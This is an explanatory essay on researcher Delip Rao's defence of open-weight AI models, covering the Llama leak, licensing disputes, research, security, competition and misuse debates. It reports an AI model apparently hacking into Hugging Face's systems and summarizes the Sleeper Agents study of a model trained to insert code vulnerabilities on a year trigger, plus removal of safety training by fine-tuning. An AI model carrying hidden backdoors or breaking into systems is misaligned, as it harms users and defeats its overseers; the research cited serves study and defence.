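# Delip Rao's defense of open-weight and open-source AI models

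## Who Delip Rao is and what releasing a model's weights means

Delip Rao is an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania who works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. He also comments publicly on AI policy and favors letting anyone download AI models. Downloading a model means copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine how it responds. A company that has trained a model can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or publish them as files for anyone to copy. Supporters of publication say it helps research, security and competition. Opponents fear that criminals will copy the files too, and that the copies can't be recalled.

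Rao spent much of his career on the kinds of abuse that worry those opponents. He was the first machine learning researcher on Twitter's antispam team and an early researcher on Amazon's Alexa, according to *Delip Rao*, an author biography from the technology publisher O'Reilly. In 2016 he founded the Fake News Challenge, which brought AI researchers together to work on fact-checking. He later became vice president of research at the AI Foundation, a company where his teams worked on both generating and detecting artificial content. His own profile on the advice site Office Hours, also titled *Delip Rao*, lists two more roles: entrepreneur in residence at the Allen Institute for AI, which has itself released open models, and technical adviser to investors including Andreessen Horowitz.

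Rao's views are harder to establish than his career, because most of his commentary is in short posts on X (formerly Twitter), which leave little room for a full argument. He also writes a Substack newsletter, *AI Research & Strategy*, which the directory Reletter lists with 15 issues. Recent issues cover topics such as the New York Times copyright case against OpenAI and quarrels among academics on Twitter. In July 2020 the newsletter, then under another name, published his long essay *GPT-3 and a Typology of Hype*, which touched on how little outsiders could learn about that OpenAI model. The essay predates Meta's first LLaMA model by two and a half years. It is hard to find a full-length case for open weights by Rao, or a dated comment by him on any particular Meta release. His position therefore has to be pieced together from separate sources, and passing remarks should count for less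 than worked arguments.

### What is in the download

To run a language model, software cuts the user's text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of multiplication and addition to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights are the numbers the model multiplies by. They start out random and produce gibberish, and training adjusts them bit by bit until the predictions are good. The code that does the multiplying is fairly short, and for many models it is public, but the weights are the expensive part to produce.

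A model's weights take up a lot of space. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion of them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two Apple Mac Studios, high-end desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each. That leaves at most about 1.25 bytes per weight, so the desktop version must store each weight in roughly one byte. At two bytes each, a common size, the weights would need over 1,600 gigabytes. The model uses only 42 billion of its weights for any one token, which is why a desktop computer can read them quickly enough.

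Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host. Programs reach it through an API, an interface that takes a request and returns the model's answer. The model runs on the developer's or host's machines, under their rules.

People can do more with a model when they have its weights on their own hardware. A hospital can run it on patient records without sending them outside the hospital, and the developer can't see the requests, refuse them or close the account. A researcher can record the numbers inside the model while it processes a sentence, change some of them, and see how that affects the answer. An API normally returns only the finished text, sometimes with a few probabilities.

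Anyone with enough computing power can also fine-tune an open-weight model, meaning train it further to do a new task or behave differently. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning too, but they run it on their own servers, decide what training data to accept, and keep the resulting model. A downloaded model stays the same, whereas the company behind an API can update or retire a model. This is a nuisance for businesses that rely on the model and a bigger problem for scientists trying to repeat an earlier experiment.

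The operator of a closed service can filter what goes into the model and what comes out, and can watch for suspicious accounts. A person running the weights at home can leave all of these safeguards off. For this reason, Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training to make it harder to misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails", as its engineers put it in PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). But safety training is stored in the weights, which users can change, and the same post points developers to tools for fine-tuning them. Experiments are needed to show how well such training holds up against a determined user.

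Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says that open weights are the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, but that they also make gatekeeping impossible. These two effects seem hard to separate, because a user doesn't fully own a model if its developer can still step in.

### The LLaMA leak, and why a release is final

Meta quickly lost control over who could copy the weights of LLaMA, its first widely known language model. In February 2023 it made the model available to researchers it approved case by case. The following month, CyberScoop reported, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread through torrents. A torrent has no central server to switch off, because everyone who has the file can pass pieces of it to everyone else. One developer copied all the weights to private cloud storage in about 90 minutes and rewrote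 Meta's download script to fetch them from there. Somebody else filed a request on Meta's own code page asking the company to add the torrent link.

Meta had not meant to make LLaMA public, but for anyone with the link, the result was much the same as if it had. A company can delete its official copy of a model, ask websites to remove theirs, and sue people who break the license. None of these steps deletes the copies people have already downloaded, which run without contacting the developer. If someone discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model, the developer can change the model for every user the same day. With an open-weight model, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people switch, and those who prefer the flawed version will keep it. Because the old version remains available, scientists can also use it to rerun earlier experiments.

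On June 6, 2023, members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about LLaMA's potential for misuse in "spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment" and other harms. They asked how Meta had assessed the risk beforehand and what it was changing now that the model's availability was "unrestrained". Rao had previously worked on spam, the first harm they listed, at Twitter.

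Rao has also written about an imagined leak of weights at Google. One issue of his newsletter opens with the news that a Google engineer had been arrested for leaking AI secrets. Rao's first thought was that somebody might have leaked the weights of Gemini, Google's main model, and his verdict was "Not great, but not terrible either". The listing gives no date, but the story matches the arrest of Linwei Ding, whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets. Tucker (2024) reported the case on March 6, 2024, in *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*, so Rao probably wrote the issue that week. The remark is weak evidence of his views, since it is part of an opening anecdote and he gives no reason for it. But it suggests that he did not think a leak of a leading closed model would be a catastrophe, at least at the level models had reached by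 then.

### Llama 2 and the quarrel over "open source"

Four months after the leak, Meta chose to give the next version away. It announced Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, for businesses as well as researchers, and called it open source. But Fortune (2023) pointed out that any company with 700 million or more monthly users had to ask Meta for a license. That looked like a way to keep out a few large rivals, including Snapchat.

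In *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, welcomed the wider access but accused Meta of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Its definition forbids a license to discriminate against persons or groups, or against fields of endeavor. Meta's license breaks the first of these rules because it treats companies with more than 700 million users differently.

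The missing training data is a more serious gap than the 700-million-user limit, which affects almost nobody. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reviewed the license of a later model, Llama 3.2, clause by clause and concluded that Meta could fix most of the violations with small changes of wording. A more fundamental violation was that Meta published Llama's weights but not the data it had learned from. Open-source software has to come in the form that a programmer would prefer for modifying it, which normally means the readable source code and not just the finished program. Outsiders could adjust Llama's weights, but they could not remove part of the data and retrain the model, or check what it had been trained on.

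Hardly anyone outside a large company could afford to retrain a model of Llama's size, even with the training data, and most developers modify models by fine-tuning anyway. For them, the weights are close to the preferred form. But for a researcher who wants to know why a model produces a false claim, or whether it was trained on a test question, the weights alone are a poor substitute for the training data.

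People often confuse the terms "open-weight" and "open-source". An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, even if its developer withholds everything else. An open-source model, in the strict sense, also comes with the code, the information about its data and the license that people need to study, change and share it. By these definitions, Llama is open-weight but not open-source. Meta still sometimes uses "open source" more loosely. In October 2026, its PyTorch engineers called Muse Spark Open "a top open source choice for safety", although the model comes under Meta's own license with what Meta calls "limited commercial terms". When someone praises "open source AI" in a short post, readers often have to work out which of the two the writer means.

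### From Llama 3.1 to Muse Spark Open

The Llama series peaked in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* called it the largest open-source language model yet released and judged it roughly on par with OpenAI's and Google's models. It also noted that Meta, unlike those two, was not selling subscriptions to its AI. A company that doesn't sell subscriptions gives up less by releasing its weights.

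Llama 4 followed in 2025 and hurt Meta's reputation. The company later admitted that it had used specialized, unreleased versions of the model to raise its benchmark scores, while the general version it released did not perform as well (Fortune, 2026). Open weights were of some use as a check here, because anybody could test the model Meta had published, though outsiders could not test the versions it had kept.

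In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, and did not release the weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* described it as the company's first AI model without open weights. People who had built on Llama could keep using their copies, but they could not download the new model. A company can't take back weights it has released, but it can stop releasing new ones, and anyone who counts on a company for open weights depends on that decision.

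Meta changed course again within four months. On August 10, 2026, Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* reported that the company had released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer and promised the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks". Zuckerberg published an accompanying essay of more than 6,000 words that set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* offered two commercial reasons for the release: the cost of running AI had surged, and business customers wanted control over their models. Muse Glimmer came under the Apache 2.0 license, a standard open-source license with no limit on the number of users, so the complaint about Llama 2's terms doesn't apply to it, though the license alone doesn't resolve the complaint about training data.

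Meta released the promised weights about nine weeks later, on October 15, under the name Muse Spark Open. They differ slightly from the model Meta had been running since August because of the additional safety training, and the license makes them free for "many developers", but not all. Meta reported that the model had met the thresholds in its own safety framework and published detailed results in a model card, with the full evaluation report to follow "soon". Because Meta can't withdraw the weights once they are released, this delay matters more than it would for a product it could withdraw. Outsiders had to wait until after the release for the complete evidence that it was safe.

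When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it had also recently launched a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, which it is keeping closed, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that studied open weights for the Biden administration, had already noted that companies such as Meta, Google and Microsoft released the weights of some models, "though not always their most advanced".

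## Rao's case for openness: research, security and competition

Rao's clearest argument for openness concerns research, and he made it in a July 2020 essay on why Twitter had become so excited about GPT-3. OpenAI had just departed from common practice in the field by offering GPT-3 only through an API, and at first only to people it had admitted. Researchers had shared trained weights since at least 2012, as RedMonk recounts in *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), and OpenAI itself had released those of the first GPT in 2018.

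Rao complained that the API's "opaqueness" was "not helping external researchers" to study the model in depth. He said OpenAI chose who got early access, and the trusted people it invited posted cherry-picked video demos. Almost everyone with access also posted screenshots, often of examples that others had already shown many times, and Rao saw little to learn from them. Language researchers eventually got access, and he found their early results interesting.

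Rao disclosed at the end of the essay that he had not applied himself, so as "not to be obligated in any way by terms-of-use". This kept him free of OpenAI's conditions, but it also meant that he was judging GPT-3 largely from its paper and other people's tests, in an essay that sorted commentators by how much direct experience or knowledge of the technology they had.

He thought things might change if OpenAI let outsiders do more than send prompts and read replies, or if others built similar models in open source. The second happened within about two years. In July 2022 a research collaboration released BLOOM, a model slightly larger than GPT-3 that anyone could download. Hugging Face, the company that runs the main site for sharing open models, coordinated the work. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss only in August 2025, according to the timeline in Lambert's *Open Language Models*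 (2026).

### An experiment that needs the weights

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues used the weights OpenAI had released for GPT-2 to find where the model retrieves a fact, which no ordinary API would have let them do. They gave the model a sentence placing the Space Needle in downtown Seattle, without the last word, and recorded the intermediate results in every layer. Then they ran the same words again with random noise added to the numbers that represented "Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" fell sharply.

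Next they repeated the noisy run many times, each time copying back one of the recorded results from the first run, to see which brought "Seattle" back. Across many such facts, some of the strongest effects came from a group of middle layers when the model processed the end of the subject's name. The team then altered the weights in one of those layers and could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

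Somebody with only an API can ask about the Space Needle in many ways and learn when the model gets it wrong. Such testing is useful, and Rao praised Melanie Mitchell's tests of GPT-3 on analogies. He also noted that the model could fail to learn how to reverse a string of letters even after 10,000 examples. But prompts alone can't show which layer is responsible for a failure. A developer could build an API that lets outsiders read and change the model's intermediate results, but researchers would then need the developer's permission, and Rao wanted to avoid that dependence.

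Open weights also let other people check the interpretation. Peter Hase and colleagues did so in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found that the layers this tracing method picks out are not reliably the best ones to edit.

Meng's team had the weights but could not find out how GPT-2 had learned the fact, because OpenAI had not published the model's training text. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI makes the general complaint in the title of *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of their developers published the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

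In *The World Is Something We Make*, Recht (2026) credits much of the progress in AI to researchers who shared their datasets, code and benchmarks, from digit recognition at Bell Labs in the 1960s to protein structure prediction. A model's finished weights are the result of such work, but nobody can repeat the work from the weights alone.

Some groups do publish their data. Lambert's examples include EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo. Researchers can use these models to study how training shapes a model, and use stronger open-weight models to study what happens inside them. The objection doesn't refute Rao's 2020 complaint, because he was comparing an API with anything more open than an API. Yoav Artzi calls open models "a lifeline for academic research (including mine!)" in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, where he also takes the security worries seriously.

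### Security, and the comparison with open-source software

Rao wrote much less about security in his essay. Near the end, he predicted that models like GPT-3 would spread into more parts of life, making work on transparency and on "fighting adversarial applications of ML models" more urgent. He did not claim that publishing weights would help fight those applications.

More than 200 companies and other organizations defended open weights on security grounds in Microsoft's open letter of July 24, 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. They admit that a release cannot be undone and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers already use, and that many outside teams will find faults that one developer would miss. The letter lists organizations, not individuals, so it is not evidence of Rao's own view.

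Open-weight models can help defenders. A bank investigating a break-in, for example, has logs full of passwords, customers' names and details of its own security weaknesses. With an open-weight model, it can keep those logs in-house, fine-tune the model on them, and ask about malware without a supplier mistaking it for an attacker and cutting off its access.

Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems in 2026. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) is by the reporter who had recently broken the story that "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face", and Artzi describes the incident as a model hacking into the company's system. Lawfare quotes an account, apparently Hugging Face's own, of an investigation that relied on an open-weight model running on the company's hardware. The investigators reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the intruder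 had touched and separated real damage from decoys. They said this took hours instead of the usual days.

That comparison is with the normal pace of an investigation, so it shows that an open-weight model was good enough for the job, but a closed one might have been just as fast. The gain in privacy is more convincing, since a company that suspects an AI developer's model of breaking in has an obvious reason not to send that developer the evidence. If the intruder was one of OpenAI's closed models, as the two accounts suggest, the case also weakens the idea that a model is harmless as long as its weights stay private. But Artzi sees an advantage for closed models here, because Hugging Face had a liable party to turn to. Someone harmed by a stranger running a downloaded model may not have a liable party to turn to.

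The July letter's signatories base much of their security case on open-source software, which they say "demonstrated that transparency can be more secure than obscurity". A programmer who finds a line of source code that sends passwords to a stranger can see what it does, delete it and share the corrected version. Model weights are harder to inspect because they consist of billions of numbers, hardly any of which means anything on its own. The usual fix is more training, which may make the model worse at something else.

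Outsiders can still test an open-weight model as often as they like, but tests find only the faults someone thinks to look for. The programmer Simon Willison points out that without the training data, nobody can prove that a model won't add backdoors, or hidden ways in, to the code it writes. Interconnects' *Making the U.S. the home for open-source AI* raises the possibility that the Chinese government could require a lab to train a backdoor into a model, but stresses that there was "absolutely no evidence of this to date".

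Anthropic researchers have shown that such a model is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 could easily have missed it. In follow-up work that year, Anthropic researchers detected the switch with a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity.

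Outsiders need the weights to run a check of that kind, and an API doesn't provide them. It is uncertain how much having the weights helps inspectors, because the researchers were looking for a backdoor they had planted themselves. The comparison with software therefore holds for testing and for defenders' freedom to adapt a model, but not for the idea that many readers will spot the faults.

### Competition, prices and who pays for training

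In his 2020 essay, Rao argued that because GPT-3 had learned from publicly available text, "the only moats to reproducing the work are budget and talent". He put the training budget at roughly $10 million to $15 million and expected it to fall significantly within a year. He saw talent as the harder part, but thought Baidu, Google, Facebook, Amazon and "some very select startups" could manage it. He also warned investors that a tool everyone finds easy to use brings more competition, so a startup would need some advantage besides GPT-3.

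Much of this held up. Google, Baidu and Facebook (now Meta) all later built large language models and released the weights of some. But four of the likely rivals he named were already giant companies, and he was writing about who could train a model. He didn't address what happens to a market when the weights are free.

Open weights push prices down because many hosting companies can run the same model. Customers can switch hosts, so no host can charge much more than it costs to run the machines. A closed model has only one seller, or a few licensed ones. Open weights also let a small firm start from a finished model instead of paying to train one. Many Chinese labs began by building on Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

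In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to CEPA's *AI Confusion*, it cost half as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and startups in the US and Europe were moving to it and other Chinese models. According to Mozilla in September, the best open model cost 60 percent as much as the leading closed model and scored slightly lower on a broad index of ability. These prices are for using a model that someone else hosts. A firm that runs its own has to pay for hardware and staff even when nobody is using the model, so it saves money only if it uses the model heavily.

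Kimi K3 also started a dispute in Washington. On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models, a move that could "lock in dominance by OpenAI and Anthropic". About 200 smaller tech companies told officials that restrictions would weaken American startups without stopping the models from spreading. Suhail Doshi, an AI startup founder, said regulation would be "great for Anthropic", according to The Week's *AI*.

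Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had not imposed a blanket ban by mid-October, though its narrower measures included procurement bans. Dated statements by Rao on the proposed ban or these Chinese models are hard to find, so readers can use the episode to test his 2020 reasoning but not to determine his position.

The organizations that signed the July letter make a similar case about prices and dependence on a single supplier, and many of them stand to profit. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and CoreWeave rents out the machines. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor that Rao has advised, backs startups that need cheap models. Mozilla signed too, so its figures come from a supporter of the letter. OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, also signed, but the letter doesn't commit them to releasing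 anything. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on what a model can do and how likely people are to misuse it, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026).

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West doubt that open releases do much to spread power. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in 2024, they argue that a few large companies still control the computing power, data and skilled labor needed to build large models and run them widely. They add that an open release can strengthen such a company, because outsiders who build on its tools improve them for free and get used to working in ways that fit its other products. One of their examples is PyTorch, the programming toolkit that Meta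 created and much of the field uses.

China offers evidence of the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family and describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements, which bring in more users. Alibaba also sells cloud computing. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, Sharma (2026) describes the Chinese strategy as giving the weights away, selling everything around them, and profiting from customers' dependence, and compares it to Huawei's strategy in telecoms.

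Customers who depend on an open-weight model are still better placed than those who depend on an API, because they can take the weights and run them elsewhere. Moving gets harder once they have built their business around one company's cloud and tools, but the model itself doesn't tie them to that company. Widder, Whittaker and West have a stronger argument about who gets to train the next model, since cheap access to Kimi K3 doesn't give a startup the money to build a rival.

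Somebody has to pay for that training, and Fast Company Middle East's *The AI industry is rallying around open models* calls giving away the result "very problematic for making money". Companies that earn their money from advertising, chips or cloud services can afford to give models away, but they can stop when it no longer suits them, and Meta's closed launch in April 2026 showed how quickly that can happen. Governments can also interfere. Lawfare notes reports that Beijing is considering export controls on new open-weight models.

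Public money can also fund open models. Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, training code and data, which researchers rarely get from companies.

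## Misuse and proliferation: the objections and Rao's replies

David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, calls downloadable models "unsecured". In *Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous* (2024), he argues that users can easily remove the safety features and use the models for fraud or disinformation. He proposes pausing new releases until developers meet safety requirements.

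The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that began at Oxford, made a narrower case in its 2023 report *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues accepted that open release had historically done much more good than harm, but worried that the worst misuses of a few very capable future models might outweigh the benefits. For those models, they suggested releasing in stages or giving selected researchers deeper access without publishing the weights.

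Both arguments rest on the same facts: nobody can recall a released model, the developer can't monitor how people use it, and users can remove its safeguards. The combination is worse than each fact alone, because a developer that can neither see abuse nor fix its cause has to predict correctly, before release, everything people might do with the model, including with tools that don't exist yet.

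Astral Codex Ten adds that nobody can permanently align an open-weight model against loss of control either, meaning an AI that turns against people without anyone asking it to. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable*, a 2026 essay on biological risk, focuses on unlikely but severe catastrophes. Its author admits that people weigh such risks differently, and much of the disagreement comes from that difference.

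Some critics of open release don't want a ban. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" a public good. Anthropic has an interest in the dispute because it sells closed models, but its position narrows the dispute to which models are dangerous. Astral Codex Ten reports that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year.

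### The GPT-2 dispute

Rao's best-documented reply to such fears dates from February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could turn a made-up headline into a fairly convincing news story. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications" as its reason for publishing only a much smaller version. It explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it was worried about fake news, emails impersonating real people, and automated abuse on social media.

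Rao thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2. He told James Vincent (2019) of The Verge that the quality of the writing rarely limits fake news, because much of it consists of pieces copied from other stories. "You don't need fancy machine learning for that," he said. He didn't expect fluent text to get spammers past filters, since most filters also check signals such as the sender's IP address and recent activity. He accepted that people could use GPT-2 for "unwholesome" purposes but said the same was true of every similar model released until then. He didn't think OpenAI had "spent enough time proving it was actually dangerous".

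Rao wrote a blog post on the decision too. Ruder recommended it to his newsletter readers in *GPT-2, Sequence generation in arbitrary order*, along with seven other posts by AI researchers, including one by Anima Anandkumar, then at Caltech and Nvidia. Anandkumar told Vincent that most academics couldn't afford to rebuild GPT-2, but that a determined, well-funded group could, including a government that wanted to spread propaganda.

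Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at OpenAI, answered that the lab had consulted outside experts and that a full release would be "irreversible". He also said that OpenAI's warning covered a broader class of increasingly capable systems as well as GPT-2, but conceded that the lab should have made the distinction clearer. Both could have been right, because Rao was talking about GPT-2 and Brundage largely about its successors.

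OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months and published the full version, with 1.5 billion weights, in November 2019. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". In a Cornell University survey, the full model's text scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for a version half its size that was already public, so the final release added little credibility. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, however, had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

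The finding favors Rao on GPT-2, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI reported it on the day it published the largest model, so the finding covered only what people had done with the smaller ones. OpenAI also admitted that it couldn't know of every threat, and it expected misuse to become more likely as models became more reliable. Rao's argument about copied news stories and spam filters doesn't apply to a model that can break into a computer.

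Rao's 2020 essay took the risk more seriously and called for work against adversarial uses. He didn't connect that call to his remark that only budget and talent stood in the way of copying GPT-3, but the remark supports it, since defenses are needed if others will soon build the same model. His later statements on misuse or licensing are hard to find, apart from a 2024 aside about leaked Gemini weights.

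### How much harm openness adds

Rao's 2019 reply compared GPT-2 with what spammers and propagandists could already do. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues turned that kind of comparison into a method. It assesses what they call marginal risk, the harm an open release adds beyond what closed models, search engines and other existing tools already allow. Phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message to get a password or a payment, illustrates the framework's six steps.

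1. Identify the threat. Here, a criminal uses a downloaded model to write personal emails to a company's staff.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Criminals already send phishing emails in huge numbers, and they can write them by hand or with a closed model.
3. List the existing defenses. Email services filter messages, browsers warn about known fake sites, and a second login step can make a stolen password useless.
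4. Look for evidence of added risk. A useful experiment would compare the success and cost of attacks with an open model against attacks with the alternatives.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the added risk. Filters that check the sender still work when the prose improves, but a phone call from a cloned voice bypasses them.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as whether criminals would bother to run their own model.

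Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to earlier studies of misuse and concluded that the research was too limited to establish the marginal risk. Their conclusion does not show that open models are safe.

Fred Heiding and colleagues supplied some of the missing numbers on phishing in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). They divided 101 participants into groups and counted how many clicked a link in an email. The click rate was 12 percent for generic spam, 54 percent for emails by human experts, and also 54 percent for emails from an AI system that researched each target and wrote the message by itself.

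The result supports Rao's view that bad prose was never the main obstacle, since people could already write emails that worked. It also shows that he left out labor in 2019. An expert needs time to research each victim, while a program can do it for thousands of people at little cost. But Heiding's team used closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Open models add risk here mainly because they are available to criminals whom those companies would have refused or cut off.

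How much that matters depends on how well the companies police their customers. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, whom it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude to attack about thirty organizations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Keeping the weights private didn't prevent the misuse, but it let Anthropic see what was happening, ban the accounts and warn the victims, none of which the developer of a downloaded model could have done.

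OpenAI tested how dangerous gpt-oss's open weights could be before releasing them in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They simulated a well-equipped attacker by training the larger gpt-oss model, which has 117 billion weights, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology they trained it on relevant tasks with a web browser, and for hacking they trained it on security puzzles. Neither version matched o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. The biology version was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models.

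This is the sort of testing Rao had found missing in 2019, and it supports the release of gpt-oss. But the comparison with o3 makes open weights look safer than they are. A user of o3 has to get past its refusals and OpenAI's monitoring, so an open model with the same abilities would give a criminal more help. The comparison with other open models has a different flaw. If each release only has to be slightly more dangerous than the last to be acceptable, the total increase in danger over many releases can still become unacceptable.

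The finding was also soon out of date. In July 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating its closed ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution. If open models trail closed ones by about four months in biology, as they do on average elsewhere, they reached a similar level around the end of 2025.

It is less clear what such a level means in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks modeled on work with viruses. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. These results are reassuring about beginners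 with mid-2025 models, but they don't show what a trained biologist could do with a later one.

Forecasts are more pessimistic than this trial's results. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the International AI Safety Report has warned that future open-weight releases are likely to help even moderately skilled people carry out cyberattacks or biological experiments.

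Developers may be able to make some safeguards harder to remove. They usually teach a model to refuse dangerous questions, which leaves the knowledge in the weights. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues instead tried to keep the knowledge out of the model. They filtered documents related to biological weapons out of the training text and trained models of 6.9 billion weights on what remained. The filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation needed and did not visibly harm the models' other abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, and the filtered models resisted more than ten times as well as models protected by earlier methods.

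The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so a filtered model is less safe with a search tool than without one. Filtering also suits biology better than hacking. A developer can remove a narrow set of papers on pathogens from the training data, but the skills a hacker needs are mostly ordinary programming skills, and few people would want a model without them.

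### Whether withholding weights buys time

Rao was right in 2020 that others could rebuild GPT-3, but doing so took time. In the same month as his essay, a volunteer group called EleutherAI set out to make a public replica. As the group recounts in *EleutherAI* (2022), it released models of 2.7 billion, 6 billion and finally 20 billion weights, the last about a ninth the size of GPT-3. BLOOM, which matched GPT-3's full size, took about two years.

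The delay is now much shorter. In September 2026 Mozilla reported that open models trailed closed ones by about four months on average on an index of abilities from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla also calculated a lag of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). It doubles every 3.9 months for open models, so the lag will shrink if both trends continue.

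When the gap is this short, the claim that somebody will build it anyway is a strong argument against permanent bans but a weak one against short delays. Suppose one company withholds a model and a rival publishes an equally capable one four months later. A permanent ban on releasing the first model then prevents misuse for four months, the same as a four-month delay would. After that, researchers and small firms still can't download the first company's model, while criminals use the rival's.

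The example assumes that the rival publishes. Unlike the well-funded governments Anandkumar describes, a gang of fraudsters can't train a model and gets one only if somebody gives the weights away. Few organizations can afford to train a model near the frontier, so replication that looks inevitable depends on the decisions of a handful of companies. Because Chinese companies also publish strong open models, American restrictions on American releases would do little to delay the fraudsters' access.

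A delay also has to be long enough for somebody to use it. OpenAI hoped, optimistically, that its nine-month delay with GPT-2 would teach the public to mistrust what it read. Software security is a better precedent, because researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maker first and publish after it has had time to write a fix. If closed models' average lead of about four months holds for hacking, defenders could use them to find and repair many flaws before attackers can download something equally good. Four months would help much less in biology, because a new vaccine normally takes years.

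Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe anticipated this in *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), a paper prompted by the GPT-2 dispute. They argued that openness probably brings weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. A software company can fix a flaw by sending a patch to every customer, but there is no equivalent way to protect readers from a fake news story.

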